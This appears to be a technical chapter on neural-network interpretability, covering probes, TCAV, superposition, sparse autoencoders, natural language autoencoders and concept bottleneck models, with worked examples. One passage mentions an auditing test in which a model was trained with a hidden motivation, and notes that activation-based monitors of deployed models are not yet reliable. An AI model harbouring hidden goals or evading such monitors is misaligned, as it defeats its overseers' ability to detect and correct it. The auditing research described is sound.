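A linear probe looks for a concept that the researcher has chosen in advance, which means that someone has to label examples. To look for "red wing patch", the researcher runs photographs with and without one through the network, records the vectors at some layer and trains a linear classifier on them, leaving the network itself unchanged:

p = sigmoid(v·a + b)

The vector v is the direction in the layer that best separates the two groups, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. If the probe works on new photographs, the layer contains information that distinguishes the two groups. Using a linear probe matters because a neuron in the next layer also starts from a weighted sum, so it could extract the same information in one step. A more powerful classifier might succeed by working out the concept on its own, and with enough capacity it could do so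 from the raw pixels.

Accuracy on the training photographs is very weak evidence that the probe detects the concept. In a layer with 4,096 numbers, a flat boundary can separate almost any 30 images from any other 30, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on new photographs is better evidence, but the probe may still be detecting something that accompanies the concept, such as the reeds.

### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

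A probe shows that a layer contains a concept, but users usually want to know whether the concept affects the prediction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that combines a probe's direction with a gradient.

The researcher collects examples of the concept, such as pictures of striped objects, and a set of random pictures. The examples need not come from the network's training data, and some of the experiments used only 30 images from a search engine. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their vectors at a chosen layer. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the concept examples.

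Next comes the gradient. Let h be the function that the rest of the network applies to the layer's vector a to produce the logit for "zebra". The sensitivity of one picture to the concept is the rate at which the logit changes as a moves along v:

S = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a)·v

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one zebra is (2, −1), its sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step toward "striped" would raise the logit. The embedding gives this step its meaning, and the gradient determines its effect on the output. A plain gradient map scores each pixel with the same kind of derivative, but the step is a change in that pixel's brightness.

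The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures that have a positive sensitivity:

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

If 80 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. Because the score uses only the sign, a concept that raises every picture's logit by a trivial amount scores 1. TCAV also has the saturation problem of plain gradients, since a picture whose logit no longer changes with stripes has a sensitivity of zero and is not counted as positive.

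Any two sets of pictures will yield some direction v, even if it is meaningless. In the layer just before the logits, h is a weighted sum with the same gradient for every picture, so every direction, even a meaningless one, gets a score of exactly 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. A meaningless direction should give scores that vary around 0.5, while a real concept should give consistent ones. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, with a correction for testing two hypotheses, and report only concepts that pass.

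A concept can pass the test without being important. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.009, so a mean of 0.53 passes easily. The test also cannot detect a badly chosen concept set, because it would produce the same error in every run.

On two widely used image classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. These results are plausible but don't show that the method is faithful. The researchers also ran an experiment with captions in the images, where they knew roughly what the right answer was. To check that a direction matched its concept, they sorted pictures by their cosine similarity to it. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first, perhaps because the people in the CEO photographs wore suits and ties. So the direction stood for whatever set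 those photographs apart, including the clothes.

Related concepts, such as brown and black hair, often have overlapping directions. To compare them more finely, the researcher can train the classifier on one concept against its rivals, such as stripes against dots and meshes, instead of against random pictures. Overlap between related concepts reflects a real resemblance, but overlap between unrelated features may have another cause.

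### More features than dimensions

A layer with 4,096 numbers has only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a network may have a use for many more features than that. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a network that squeezes a list of features x through a smaller layer and tries to restore it:

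x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The training error weights each feature by its importance. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on how often they were active. When all five were always active, it represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each was zero 90 percent of the time, it represented all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

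The pentagon example shows why it matters that features are rarely on. If each direction has length 1 and only feature 1 is on, the resulting vector has a dot product of 1 with its own direction, 0.31 with the two adjacent directions and −0.81 with the other two. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and 0 for the others, and larger weights could bring the 0.69 back up to 1. But if features 1 and 3 are on together, each gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is negative, so the ReLU sets both to 0. Feature 2, which lies between them and is off, gets 0.31. If each feature is on 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together in 8 percent of cases, compared with 81 percent if each is on half the time.

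An individual number in such a layer has no single meaning, because it is part of several features. The inputs that activate one neuron most strongly could therefore seem unrelated.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the separate features from the mixed vectors. Its encoder turns a vector a into a much longer list of activations f, and its decoder rebuilds a as a sum of learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on, which together make up the dictionary:

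f = ReLU(W_e a + b_e)

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_d

The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation:

loss = |a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The penalty makes the autoencoder use few directions at a time, and λ sets the balance between using fewer directions and reconstructing the input accurately. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening them and shrinking the activations, without using fewer directions.

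On the pentagon, the vector for feature 1 alone equals 1 × d₁, but it also equals 1.62 × d₂ + 1.62 × d₅. The first description has a total activation of 1 and the second has 3.24, so the correct one has the lower penalty. When features 1 and 3 are on together, however, their sum equals 0.62 × d₂. The penalty is then lower for feature 2, which is absent, than for features 1 and 3, which are present, and researchers could not detect the mistake from the vector alone. To find out whether dictionaries recover the true features, researchers need tests in which they know those features.

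Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels in advance, but its dictionary entries are unnamed. Someone has to look at the inputs that activate each entry and decide what they share. A dictionary for a language model can have millions of entries, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses another language model to describe them and introduces five techniques for scoring the descriptions.

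Researchers dispute how much large networks rely on superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers, including Cammarata himself, misread the original evidence. He and a colleague had found a "car" feature in an image classifier that seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons and recovered by later neurons. On re-examination, no later neuron read that combination. He also retrained the classifier with ordinary improvements to its architecture, and nearly every neuron in its last layer became interpretable, whereas earlier work had found almost none that were.

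In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also concluded in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, that neurons are sparse and can be described concisely. Cammarata presents his account as a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what he counts as one job and how many weak activations he includes. The toy model proves only that training can produce superposition under certain conditions, which is compatible with his findings. If he is right, a sparse autoencoder is often an unnecessary step. Researchers still use them, and the June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool.

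### Readable and used

A model may not use a concept that a researcher can read from one of its layers. It is easy to assume otherwise with any of these methods, as the "car" combination illustrates. Suppose a layer consists of two numbers, one for the red patch and one for the reed, and the logit is 3 times the first. A probe can detect the reed perfectly, but changing the second number doesn't affect the logit. The layer may encode the reed only because earlier layers computed it along with everything else, or because it helps with another class.

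TCAV comes closer to measuring whether the network uses a concept, because its gradient depends on what later layers do. But the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the vector. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ = c + n and a₂ = n, where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and n is the photograph's brightness, which varies independently. Adding the concept changes only a₁, so it moves the vector along (1, 0). The best detector is a₁ − a₂, which equals c, so the concept vector v points along (1, −1).

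Now suppose the logit is −a₂. Adding the concept to a photograph changes only a₁, so the logit stays the same. But the gradient is (0, −1), which has a positive dot product with v for every photograph. The TCAV score is therefore 1 in every repetition, even though the concept has no effect on the output.

The direct way to test whether a model uses a direction is to change the vector substantially along it and observe the output. Researchers call this steering when the model is a language model. Even a successful change shows only that the model responds to that direction, since a large step can produce vectors that no real input would. Researchers can also trace which later components read the direction. A post in the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing it will steer the model.

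### Reading large language models in 2026

At every layer, a language model has a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). The logit lens, one of the older ways to read these vectors, takes one from a middle layer and applies the model's final step early, turning it into scores for every token in the vocabulary. The Jacobian lens, introduced in 2026, averages matrices of derivatives over many positions in a text to give one linear map for each layer. The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version, which sorts the vectors into clusters and largely discards those that give poor results. It also uses relevance propagation, a technique for scoring inputs, in the backward pass. In Anthropic's tests, the improved version revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though the company presents the result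 as preliminary.

Lenses can produce only lists of tokens. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's vectors, which requires a dataset of vectors paired with questions and answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses no such labels in the main stage of training. One copy of a language model turns a vector into a passage of text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, measured by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average vector and 1 for a perfect match. This fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 after a first training stage on text summaries, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

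This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers rely on the first stage, and on a penalty for drifting from it, to keep the text in ordinary language. A good reconstruction shows that the passage as a whole carries information about the vector, but individual sentences can still be false. In one case, the text attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that did not contain it. The researchers found that false details usually fit the general theme, and that claims repeated over neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

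The researchers also tested whether the model used the information in the vector. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text for the vector at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's own vector. When they added a large enough multiple of the difference, "rabbit" disappeared and the line most often ended in "mouse" or "house". Steering worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd. This is good evidence that the vector influenced the rhyme, but it doesn't confirm the rest of the text.

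The texts have also led to findings that researchers could check independently. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the texts suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated foreign answers. In another test, an automated auditor had to find a hidden motivation that Anthropic had trained into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with these texts and less than 3 percent of the time with other tools. Because the method generates hundreds of tokens for each vector, running it on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute.

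In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's team has moved from its long-term goal of fully explaining networks toward work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their internal vectors may contain information missing from their written output. A Google DeepMind team had made a similar change a year earlier (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that translate vectors into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

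## How concept bottleneck models explain a prediction

The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose its concepts before training, whereas probes and sparse autoencoders are used to find concepts in an already trained network. Researchers built such models to recognize faces and animals in 2009, before the name existed. Ordinary networks, which predict labels directly from pixels, soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues revived the idea in 2020 with modern networks.

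### Two functions and a narrow layer

The model consists of two functions. The first, g, maps an input x to a list of k concept values, and the second, f, maps that list to a label:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

To build a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one layer to have one neuron per concept, and add a training penalty for differences between each neuron's output and the annotation for its concept. The model needs these annotations only during training.

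In the bird model, g is a large convolutional network and f is a single linear layer. A second model grades arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. It uses 36,369 X-rays and ten concepts that radiologists had rated, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Its f is a small three-layer network.

The bird annotations were noisy, so the researchers replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows were annotated with "black wings", every crow received that annotation. A photograph of a red-winged blackbird can therefore have the annotation "red wing patch" even if the wing isn't visible. This rewards g for recognizing the species from other features and predicting the patch anyway. The knee ratings, in contrast, describe each X-ray individually.

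### Three ways to train the model

In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the images, while f learns to predict the label from the true concepts. Sequential training starts with the same g but then trains f on g's predictions, so that f can adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training adjusts both functions at once to minimize a weighted sum:

loss = L_label(f(g(x)), y) + λ × (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_k)

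L_label is the label loss, and each of the other terms is the loss for one concept. As λ approaches 0, the concept losses stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for the bird task and λ = 1 for the knee task.

| Training | Bird species wrong | Error in knee grade (root mean square) |
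|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

These results were evidence in 2020 that a model can use human concepts without giving up accuracy, contrary to the common view. On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, joint training closed most of the accuracy gap by letting the label loss change the concept values, which also makes those values harder to interpret.

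### Reading and correcting a prediction

Suppose the model labels a red-winged blackbird as a Brewer's blackbird, a similar species with no red patch. With a linear f, the explanation is a list of concept values and weights. In this made-up example, there are only three concepts:

| Concept | Value | Weight for red-winged | Weight for Brewer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing patch | 0.1 | 4 | −3 |
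| Black body | 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cone-shaped bill | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the values by the weights and adding the products gives the red-winged blackbird a logit of 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 2.2, and Brewer's blackbird −0.3 + 2.0 + 0.8 = 2.5. A user who can see the photograph will notice that the value for the red patch is wrong, perhaps because the wing is in shadow. The user changes it from 0.1 to 1 and runs f again. The logits become 5.8 and −0.2, and the label changes to red-winged blackbird.

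Multiplying each concept's value by its weight gives the same scores as applying input times gradient to the concepts, so these scores also have an implicit baseline of zero. If the red patch had a value of exactly 0, it would contribute nothing to the logit for Brewer's blackbird, even though its absence distinguishes the two species. The knee model has no fixed weights to read, because its f is not linear. To explain it, a user has to change concepts and see how the grade changes, or apply an attribution method to f.

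Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by copying the true concept values from the annotations. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, as expected, because its f had learned from true values. A joint model with too small a λ did slightly worse when its concepts were corrected.

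Intervening on the bird model was more awkward because the sequential and joint versions pass logits to f, and a certain "yes" would have an infinite logit. The researchers instead used the 95th percentile of the training values for "yes" and the 5th for "no". They also corrected related attributes, such as all the wing colors, together. Interventions helped the joint model less than the independent one. They worked better on a joint version that passed probabilities, but its species error was 22.4 percent, up from 19.9 with logits. All these figures are optimistic estimates of how much a person would help, because the simulated expert never makes a mistake about a bird's attributes.

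### Leakage

A concept value can give f more information than its name suggests. Hard concepts reach f as yes or no. Soft concepts reach it as numbers, such as probabilities or logits, or as vectors. Leakage is information about the label that passes through the concept values beyond what the concepts mean. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the mutual information between the label y and the soft values ĉ, given the hard values c:

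leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose two equally common species have the same yes-or-no attributes, so the hard values leave one bit of uncertainty about the label. If g always outputs 0.97 for "red wing patch" on one species and 0.93 on the other, a user would read both numbers as "yes", but the soft values remove the uncertainty about the label, so the leakage is one bit.

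Joint training encourages such codes. The usual concept loss, again a negative logarithm, is 0.030 for a probability of 0.97 and 0.073 for 0.93. Using 0.93 instead of 0.97 therefore raises the concept loss by 0.042, which adds only 0.0004 to the total loss when λ = 0.01. Guessing between the two species gives a label loss of 0.69, and the code can remove nearly all of it. In sequential training, the label loss cannot change g, but f can still use differences that g happens to produce, such as lower confidence about smaller patches. In independent training, f is trained only on true yes-or-no values, so it cannot learn a code.

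Leakage makes the list of weights an incomplete explanation. It also interferes with interventions, because replacing 0.93 with 1 erases the code that f was using. Soon after Koh and colleagues published their models, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) found that joint knee models predicted the grade better from a single concept than that concept's true value would allow. It concluded that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used toy data whose concepts carried no information about the label. Accuracy was still high with soft concepts but fell to roughly chance with hard ones.

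*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are rarely complete. If a list for classifying animals leaves out scales, a model without leakage cannot reliably identify reptiles. In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga cut the list of bird attributes from 112 to 22. An independently trained model then identified 47.6 percent of the birds correctly. A hybrid model, which added 500 unnamed numbers to the bottleneck, identified 73.3 percent and predicted the named concepts about as well as the independently trained model.

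The hybrid responded to interventions only when its training loss included an extra term that penalizes wrong labels after every named concept has been set to its true value. With that term, an average of 4.3 of its five largest weights for a species matched those of the independent model. This is good evidence that the two models use the named concepts in a similar way. But 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much of a prediction the named concepts explain. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but still considers them useful, which is reasonable if the user knows how much is missing.

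### Passing on more, or less

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022, are meant to recover accuracy lost to the bottleneck. For each concept, the model computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". It passes f an average of the two, weighted by the predicted probability that the concept is present. An intervention sets that probability to 0 or 1, so f receives only one of the vectors. That vector can still contain other details of the image, which the intervention does not remove.

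To make f respond to interventions, the designers apply them at random during training. Without this step, the models stopped responding to them when the concept list was incomplete. The design improves accuracy, but a single number no longer fully represents each concept. Users see "red wing patch: 0.95", while f receives a vector whose other contents have no names.

Other researchers instead allowed only hard concepts. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), this usually lowers accuracy because independent training prevents the two halves of the model from adapting to each other. Hard values also discard information about the model's uncertainty. If g gives a red patch a probability of 0.51, f receives the same "yes" as it would for 0.99.

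Havasi and colleagues tried to recover some of the loss in 2022 with an autoregressive model, which predicts the concepts one at a time and bases each prediction on the earlier ones:

p(c₁, c₂, … | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × …

A concept bottleneck model that predicts concepts one after another can, for example, raise the probability of a black body once it has predicted a red wing patch. Predicting 112 attributes this way is slow, and after an intervention the model needs a sampling procedure to update the other concepts. Stochastic concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2024, are faster because they learn one joint distribution over all the concept logits. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found no sign of leakage in a hard model that captures dependencies between concepts, so modeling them need not cause leakage.

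Havasi and colleagues also added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no values for whatever the concepts leave out. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), this raises accuracy but makes the model harder to interpret and correct. Even named hard concepts can leak information if they are irrelevant to the task, according to the same paper. Eight yes-or-no values have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own code, so turning probabilities into bits does not guarantee that the bits represent the concepts they are named after.

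The trade-off remains in current designs. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) found that soft concepts leaked more than hard ones, but hard models were often less accurate and harder to train.

### Doing without concept labels

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model avoids the expense of annotating concepts for every training image. It starts from a trained network and a bank of concept vectors, which can be obtained, for example, by training linear probes on a smaller annotated set. Each image gets a score for how strongly its embedding points along each vector, and a sparse linear layer, in which most weights are zero, is trained to predict the label from these scores. Although the concepts are identified after the original network is trained, the new model does compute its predictions from the concept scores. However, the original network may not represent the chosen concepts well,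 and the new layer can use only the information about them that the embeddings contain.

In a label-free model, a language model proposes concepts for each class. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which places images and text in a shared embedding space, then scores how well each image matches each concept. These scores replace human annotations in training the concept layer.

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, compared post-hoc and label-free concept bottleneck models with the networks they came from. On bird photographs, the original network was right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 58.8 percent for a post-hoc model with 112 concepts and 74.4 percent for a label-free model with 212. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the label-free model was right 78.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.9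 percent for the original network, but it used an average of 4,238 concepts for each image, far too many for a person to read.

Label-free models also lose the assurance that a value measures the concept it is named after. CLIP may give a photograph a high score for "red wing patch" because it recognizes the bird's species, even if it doesn't detect the patch. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that a label-free model stayed almost as accurate when its concept labels were shuffled, so its accuracy is not evidence that the names are right.

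A fixed list of concepts, whether it comes from an expert or a language model, can also miss what the network relies on. Some newer models discover the concepts instead. DN-CBM, for example, trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of an existing network. It names each learned direction after the closest entry in a large vocabulary and trains a classifier on the autoencoder's activations. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, point out that names chosen this way can be brittle or too generic.

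Schrodi and colleagues discover concepts with a related technique, non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates each embedding as a sum of non-negative amounts of a limited set of directions. They then subtract a learned threshold from each concept's score and set negative results to zero. On ImageNet, this left an average of 21 of the 3,000 concepts active per image, with an accuracy of 79.0 percent. The explanation is much shorter, but the concepts have no names, so an ornithologist who could correct "red wing patch" can't correct "concept 654" until somebody works out what it detects.

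Cagliyan and colleagues use captions instead of a list of concepts. A multimodal model writes several captions for each image, software removes the class names, and a second network predicts the label from the remaining text alone. Users can read and edit everything the classifier receives. However, the classifier is an opaque language model, so the researchers still need feature attribution, using gradients and deletion tests to find out which phrases mattered.

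### Bottlenecks in language models

Sun and colleagues brought concept bottlenecks to large language models in 2025 with CB-LLM. The company Guide Labs followed in 2026 with Steerling-8B, a much larger model with about 8 billion parameters. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) described it in August as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing from left to right.

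The language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) was trained on more than a trillion tokens of text, too many for human annotators to label. Instead, an automated pipeline condensed hundreds of millions of free-form tags into a list of over 33,000 concepts and then labeled the text in short chunks. In blind ratings of how well each name fitted the words most typical of its concept, the pipeline's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that people had written.

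The concept module sits just before the model's last linear layer. It splits the final internal vector h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of learned vectors for named concepts. The second, û, is a similar sum for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns during training, and ε is the remainder. Because the last layer is linear, the logit for any token is exactly the sum of these parts' contributions. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for each token.

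This is a looser bottleneck than the one in Koh and colleagues' models. Because ε is defined as whatever the other two parts leave out, the three always add up to h, so the module blocks no information when the model runs. Training only discourages the model from relying on ε, by randomly dropping it. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing ε entirely in a smaller model, but performance fell too much. After the second stage of training, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6 percent of the size of the logit contributions, a figure that does not separate the two.

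To limit leakage, the researchers first fed true concept labels to the last layer, much as in independent training, then gradually replaced them with the model's own predictions. They also penalized overlap between the named and unnamed parts, which could otherwise contain the same information.

The effect of the concepts on accuracy is hard to isolate because comparisons with other models also reflect differences in data, compute and architecture. Before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, the model averaged 51.6 percent on seven standard tests. Six older open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8 percent. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, on a different set of tests, where the model scored 33.6 percent and five other models averaged 45.4 percent.

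Madsen and colleagues therefore also trained smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. They concluded that the module reduces performance only slightly and that the reduction does not grow with scale. The module makes up 89 percent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4 percent in Steerling-8B. This comparison is the better evidence of the module's effect on performance, though it relies on extrapolating from small models.

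Interventions have been less successful. Before the second stage of training, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed the model toward them. Adding a concept's vector brought out the concept more strongly than asking for it in a prompt, but produced worse text. Extra training on such interventions improved the scores for both concept and quality. Even then, the combined score was 1.15 out of 2, about the same as prompting had achieved with the earlier version.

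*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interventions on Steerling-8B could correct medical mistakes. The model read descriptions of patients and had to recognize emergencies and other hazards. In one set of cases, it missed 85 hazards and caught 47. For each case, the researchers changed the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of hazard. The best-performing setting corrected 17 of the misses but made 25 of the correct answers wrong. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant.

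The best-performing setting suppressed the hazard concepts instead of strengthening them, which suggests that the answers changed because of the general disturbance, not because of what the concepts mean. The test was in March 2026, five months before Madsen and colleagues' report, so its results may not apply to later versions of the model. The test also differs from correcting a bird's wing patch, because nobody had true values for the concepts. There were more than 33,000 concepts, mostly unrelated to medicine, so a doctor who knows that an answer is wrong may still not know which one to change.

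## One small network explained in all three ways

Nobody can check an explanation of Steerling-8B against every step of the model's computation, but a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand. The inputs of this one, x₁ and x₂, are switches that are either off (0) or on (1). The output y is 1 when exactly one switch is on:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

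y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The weights come from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. The textbook uses the task to show why networks need hidden layers, since the best linear model outputs 0.5 for all four inputs. In the network above, y depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂. As the sum goes from 0 to 1, y rises from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as the sum reaches 2.

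### Scores for the two switches

Whatever the input, flipping either switch changes the output by 1. A user might therefore expect both switches to get a nonzero score every time, but the two most common gradient methods often give zeros:

| Input | Gradient | Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | Change in y if either switch is flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | +1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | −1 |
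| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 |
| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | +1 |

At (1, 1) both hidden neurons are active, so a small increase in either input raises h₁ and h₂ equally and changes y at a rate of 1 − 2 = −1. The gradient also gives the correct change for fully turning off one switch, which raises the output by 1. For turning off both, adding the two effects gives a rise of 2, but the output stays at 0.

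Integrated Gradients moves both switches together from 0 to 1. The slope is +1 for the first half of the path and −1 for the second half, so the average is 0 and both switches score 0. Completeness holds because the output is 0 at both ends. But a switch can score 0 without being irrelevant. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines a feature as globally irrelevant to a function if changing it alone never changes the output, and as irrelevant at a point if the derivative there is zero. Neither switch meets either condition at (1, 1).

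Using more points along the path would not help. The two switches are interchangeable, so any method that treats them alike and satisfies completeness must give both 0. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that other paths give different attributions. Turning on x₁ first and then x₂ gives (1, −1), and the reverse order gives (−1, 1). Each pair sums to 0, but the choice between them is arbitrary, and their average is again (0, 0). Changing the baseline to (1, 0) gives (0, −1). Sarpong and Commey therefore want studies to report the path as well as the baseline.

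In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) found the same problem in a network for this task: Integrated Gradients gave identical scores to "both off" and "both on". Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies Integrated Gradients to its own attributions to score every pair of inputs. It needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so they replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation. On the network above, as the approximation approaches a true ReLU, each switch at (1, 1) gets about +0.35 on its own and −0.35 for its interaction with the other. At (0, 0) every score is 0, so the pairwise scores distinguish the two cases. However, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has more than a billion pairs of pixels to score.

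At (1, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output of 1 to x₁. The other switch scores 0 because it is at its baseline value, even though turning it on would change the output to 0.

The gradient at (1, 0) depends on a software convention. The input to h₂ is exactly 0, where the ReLU's slope changes from 0 to 1. PyTorch, a widely used library, uses a slope of 0 there, which gives (1, 1). The score for x₂ is therefore positive, even though x₂ is off and switching it on lowers the output. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, note that any slope from 0 to 1 is mathematically defensible. A slope of 1 would give (−1, −1), and a slope of ½ would give (0, 0). SmoothGrad with a little noise also gives about (0, 0), because half of the noisy copies fall on each side of the bend.

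### What the hidden layer keeps

The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same embedding, which the scores for a single input cannot show. The rest of the network therefore computes the same output for both. The hidden layer encodes how many switches are on, but not which one when only one is on.

The distances between embeddings also reflect the number of switches on rather than the output. The vector for "one on" is 1 away from the vector for "none on" and 1.41 away from the vector for "both on". The two cases with an output of 0, "none on" and "both on", are the farthest apart, at 2.24. A user who looked only at nearest neighbors would learn that the network counts switches, but could easily guess wrong about which counts lead to which output.

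A probe for "x₁ is on" must give the same answer for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so however powerful it is, it can be right on at most three of the four inputs. A probe that answers "yes" only when h₂ is above 0.5 gets three right. This 75 percent accuracy may suggest that the layer encodes the state of x₁, and it partly does, because the state of x₁ is known when neither input is on or both are.

For concept directions, the simplest method takes the average hidden vector of the inputs with the concept and subtracts the average of the others. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes this as an alternative to the original TCAV software, which by default fits a linear classifier called a support vector machine. The gradient of y with respect to the hidden vector is (1, −2) for every input, and its dot product with the direction gives the sensitivity:

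| Concept | Average with concept | Average without | Direction | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one on | (4/3, 1/3) | (0, 0) | (4/3, 1/3) | +2/3 |
| Both on | (2, 1) | (2/3, 0) | (4/3, 1) | −2/3 |
| x₁ is on | (3/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 0) | (1, 1/2) | 0 |

Scaling each direction to length 1 changes the first two sensitivities to 0.49 and −0.40. A classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the groups gives 1 and −0.71. The signs agree, but the sizes depend on how the analyst fits the direction.

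Because the network's last step is linear, each sensitivity in the table equals the average output with the concept minus the average output without it. For "both on", that is 0 − 2/3. Anyone could have calculated these numbers from the network's inputs and outputs alone.

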